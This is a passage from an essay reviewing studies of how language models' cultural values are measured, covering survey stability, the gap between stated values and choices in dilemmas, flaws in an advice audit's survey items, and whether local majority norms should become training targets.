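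The scores were much less steady. On average, the models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when they acted on a user's behalf, and 80% of the time when they judged somebody else's behaviour. So the data may support the claim that one model is more secular than another, but they don't support the claim that a model is as secular as Sweden. Didenko and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, didn't reword the prompts, and kept the two options in a fixed order. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that they could classify, so a model that tended to pick the second option would look secular and emancipative.

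Answers can also be steady because a model gives much the same ones for everybody. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had ten models fill in a 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The models' portraits of the countries resembled one another far more than the countries do, and sat near the middle of nearly every scale. By simple distance, India was the best match. Sukiennik and colleagues realised that this was an accident, since Indians' real answers happen to lie close to the global average. They proposed a different score:

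deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average / model's distance from the country

A model that ignored the country and always gave the global average would have the same numerator and denominator, so its ratio would be 1. The United States got 1.99, and Germany, Japan, India and Spain got between 1.02 and 1.13. The other 15 countries were below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh. If this reading of the formula is right, the global average would have been a better guess for those 15 than the models' answers.

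However, the ratio can be low for countries near the average even when the model's error is small. If a country is 3 points from the average and the model misses it by 6, the ratio is 0.5. If another country is 30 points from the average and the model misses it by 20, the ratio is 1.5, although the error is more than three times as large. A developer should publish both the country's distance from the average and the model's error.

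### From survey answers to advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice about a family problem than to ask it to fill in a questionnaire. Tao and colleagues warned that a model's survey answers might not predict how it behaves in everyday use, and later tests suggest that they often don't.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas from people seeking advice on Reddit, each with a set of possible actions that expressed different values. How strongly a model endorsed a value on the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with how often it chose that value in the dilemmas. The correlation was not much higher for 47 American participants, at 0.41. The ten models made almost identical choices in the dilemmas, so they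 hardly count as ten independent cases.

Rewording the prompts changed the questionnaire scores by about 9% on average and the dilemma scores by 2.5%. Concrete situations may therefore give more consistent results as well as more relevant ones. But choosing from a list of four actions is still a different task from writing advice.

How well stated values predict choices also depends on whether a model may decline to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, then compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in dilemmas. Allowing "depends" or "equal preference" in the questions about values, while still forcing a choice in the dilemmas, raised the correlation for one large Llama model from about 0.2 to 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas too brought the correlation close to or below zero for many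 models, because they then rarely chose either option. It seems that a model's firm preferences predict its choices fairly well and its weak ones don't, and that a test that forces an answer mixes the two.

Asking a model to predict its own behaviour does not replace testing it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' self-reports predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own did (0.35 versus 0.24).

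### An audit of advice

A direct way to test a model's values is to ask it for advice and score the replies. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, a dismissive doctor and a husband who wants his wife to give up her career. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them for users from ten countries, in seven languages by the paper's count. Prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

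Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a figure for each country based on the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and negative only for Japan (−0.43), which the paper attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japanese people as group-minded.

Jeripity Venkata acknowledges several limits. The study uses only ten dilemmas, so the differences between topics are suggestive. The two scoring models may share the bias they are supposed to detect, the translations came from Google Translate, and the survey answers date from 2017 to 2022.

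A more basic problem is that the survey items don't match their labels. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for China, Q75 asks how much confidence people have in universities. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States, Q71 is about confidence in the government, and Q31 is about whether men make better business executives than women. In the survey's Russian file, Q45 is about greater respect for authority.

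| Item | Label in the audit | What the survey asked about | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q31 | Obedience | Men as better business executives | Eldest child moving abroad; reporting a relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Greater respect for authority | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Career against parents' wishes; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
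| Q75 | Gender | Confidence in universities | A woman's career after marriage |

These items cover eight of the ten dilemmas. The audit's largest gap for any topic is +1.85, for a woman's career after marriage. If the audit used the items it lists, that gap is the difference between the models' advice and how much people distrust universities.

The scale is doubtful too. By the formula in the paper, a country gets exactly 1 or 5 only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer, yet China has 1.00 on Q71 and Mexico has 5.00. The unweighted American answers to Q71 give about 3.6 by that formula, where the audit has 4.10. Perhaps the calculation stretched the scale so that the lowest and highest countries fell at its ends. (All of this comes from comparing the audit with the survey's files, and is not a published criticism.)

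To check its choice of items, the audit had GPT-4o independently match each dilemma to one of the five items, and these matches agreed with the author's at a kappa of 0.62. That probably shows only that the dilemmas fit the labels. An ethnographic coder who looked up each variable in the codebook would have caught the mistake.

The scores for the advice and the comparisons between languages don't depend on the survey, so they still stand. One of the scoring models gave the replies an average of about 4.6 out of 5 for how strongly they favoured personal autonomy. With the user's country stated, Claude's advice leaned slightly more towards family and community in the local language than in English, while Gemini's leaned slightly less. So the models probably do favour personal choice, but the audit can't show how far that is from what Nigerians or Japanese people think. Even with the right survey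 items, subtracting a country's score from the advice's score would have no clear meaning, because a 4 for a piece of advice and a 4 for a country's attitude to divorce don't measure the same thing.

### Description and endorsement

The fact that most people in a country hold a norm does not by itself give a developer a reason to make a model follow it. Respect for property was nearly universal in Curry and colleagues' sample, but some places treated people as property. A dataset that recorded this norm accurately would not give a model a reason to help a slave owner find someone who had escaped.

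Modern surveys raise the same issue less starkly. GlobalOpinionQA includes the statements that men make better business executives than women and that employers should put citizens before immigrants when jobs are scarce. Suppose 60% of people in a country agree with both. A model that imitated this majority when sorting job applications would disadvantage women and immigrants, many of whom don't share the majority's view.

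There is still a serious case for fitting models to local values, because a model that ignores them gives advice based on some other set of values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment with 200 people in which conversations with language models temporarily shifted participants' priorities towards personal concerns. The experiment can't show whether such shifts accumulate, but it suggests that it matters whose values a model starts from. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) notes that governments and researchers increasingly discuss this as a matter of cultural or digital sovereignty, and Didenko and colleagues describe state-funded models meant to reduce dependence on foreign ones.

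Sovereignty, however, is an argument about who should decide. It could justify letting a country's public or parliament choose how a model behaves there, but they wouldn't necessarily choose to have it copy the average survey answer.

One argument for common limits is that local norms burden some people. In another of the audit's dilemmas, the user has been severely anxious for almost a year, and their family is pressing them not to see a therapist because it would bring shame. A model that defers to the local majority will fail this user in places where most people share the family's view, which is also where the user will have the most trouble finding other support. Human rights law is one possible source for such limits. Anthropic trained the model that Durmus and colleagues studied partly on principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

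*AlignCultura* (2026) tests a more modest version, in which models must be helpful, honest and harmless on cultural questions at the same time. Models with cultural training did best, with averages of up to 49%. General-purpose models tended to apply dominant norms everywhere, and some open models were so cautious that their answers lost anything specific to the culture. The paper concludes that the three standards are necessary together but still miss diversity within cultures and disputed norms. Common limits, such as those in declarations of rights, also leave most everyday questions open, such as how to borrow a canoe.

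A third option is to ask the people affected. Jeripity Venkata writes that the right response depends on what users in each culture want, and that the audit didn't measure this. In the dilemma about the wife's career, the woman tells the model she doesn't want to give up her job. If the model supported her less because her country scored as traditional, it would be counting other people's opinions against her stated wish.

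Asking people what they want also has problems. They may say what their family wants to hear, the user is often not the only person affected, and a developer needs a default before a conversation begins. A developer could show people two replies to the same dilemma. One would give the advice the majority would give, and the other would explain what the majority expects and leave the decision to the user. It would make sense to report the preferences of young wives separately from those of husbands and parents, because an average would hide any conflict between them.

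Whichever of these views a developer takes, a recorded norm is useful as information. The model can warn the woman that both families will probably take it badly if she keeps working, without telling her that they are right. This requires only an accurate description of what people expect. It isn't a complete solution, because a model that brought up the families' disapproval in every reply would pressure her too.

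### Knowledge tests, bias audits and training targets

How much a developer has to prove depends on how they use the data. The requirements below are inferences from the evidence above, not an established standard.

| Use | Claim | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The model knows what a group expects | The answer key is right for that group and date, and the model's answers survive rewording |
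| Bias audit | The model fits some groups better than others | The entries are about equally accurate for every group, and the difference is larger than the noise |
| Training target | The model should act as the entries describe | Each entry is right, the trained behaviour carries over to real conversations, and there is a good reason to want it |

A knowledge test is the easiest use of the data to defend because it makes no claim about what the model should do. A model can earn full marks for knowing a norm that it would never recommend. But the test questions have to be about the group. A dataset can contain the answer to "What do most people in this country expect of a wife?", whereas the answer to "Should a wife give up her job?" mixes what the model knows with what it favours. It should also be clear from each question whether it is about the norm or about what people do.

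A bias audit can tolerate some wrong entries, provided they are spread evenly across countries. If the answer key is 98% right for one country and 80% right for another, a model that answers every question correctly will score 98% and 80%, and the audit will report an 18-point bias that comes entirely from errors in the key. To support a claim about a model's advice, an audit has to test that advice. An audit can report that a model leans towards some countries, but calling this a fault requires an argument about what the model ought to do.

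For a training target, it matters little whether the model's answers were stable beforehand, since training is supposed to change them. The developer has to check afterwards that the new behaviour is stable and appears in ordinary conversations. Accuracy on average isn't enough for this use either. The developer also needs a reason for wanting the behaviour beyond its being common, especially where it would harm a minority or the weaker members of a family.

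A developer without such a reason can still train on the entry as a fact about the group. If a good survey finds that most people in a country expect a wife to leave her job, the finding supports teaching a model to report that expectation when a user asks, but not to tell a wife to leave her job.
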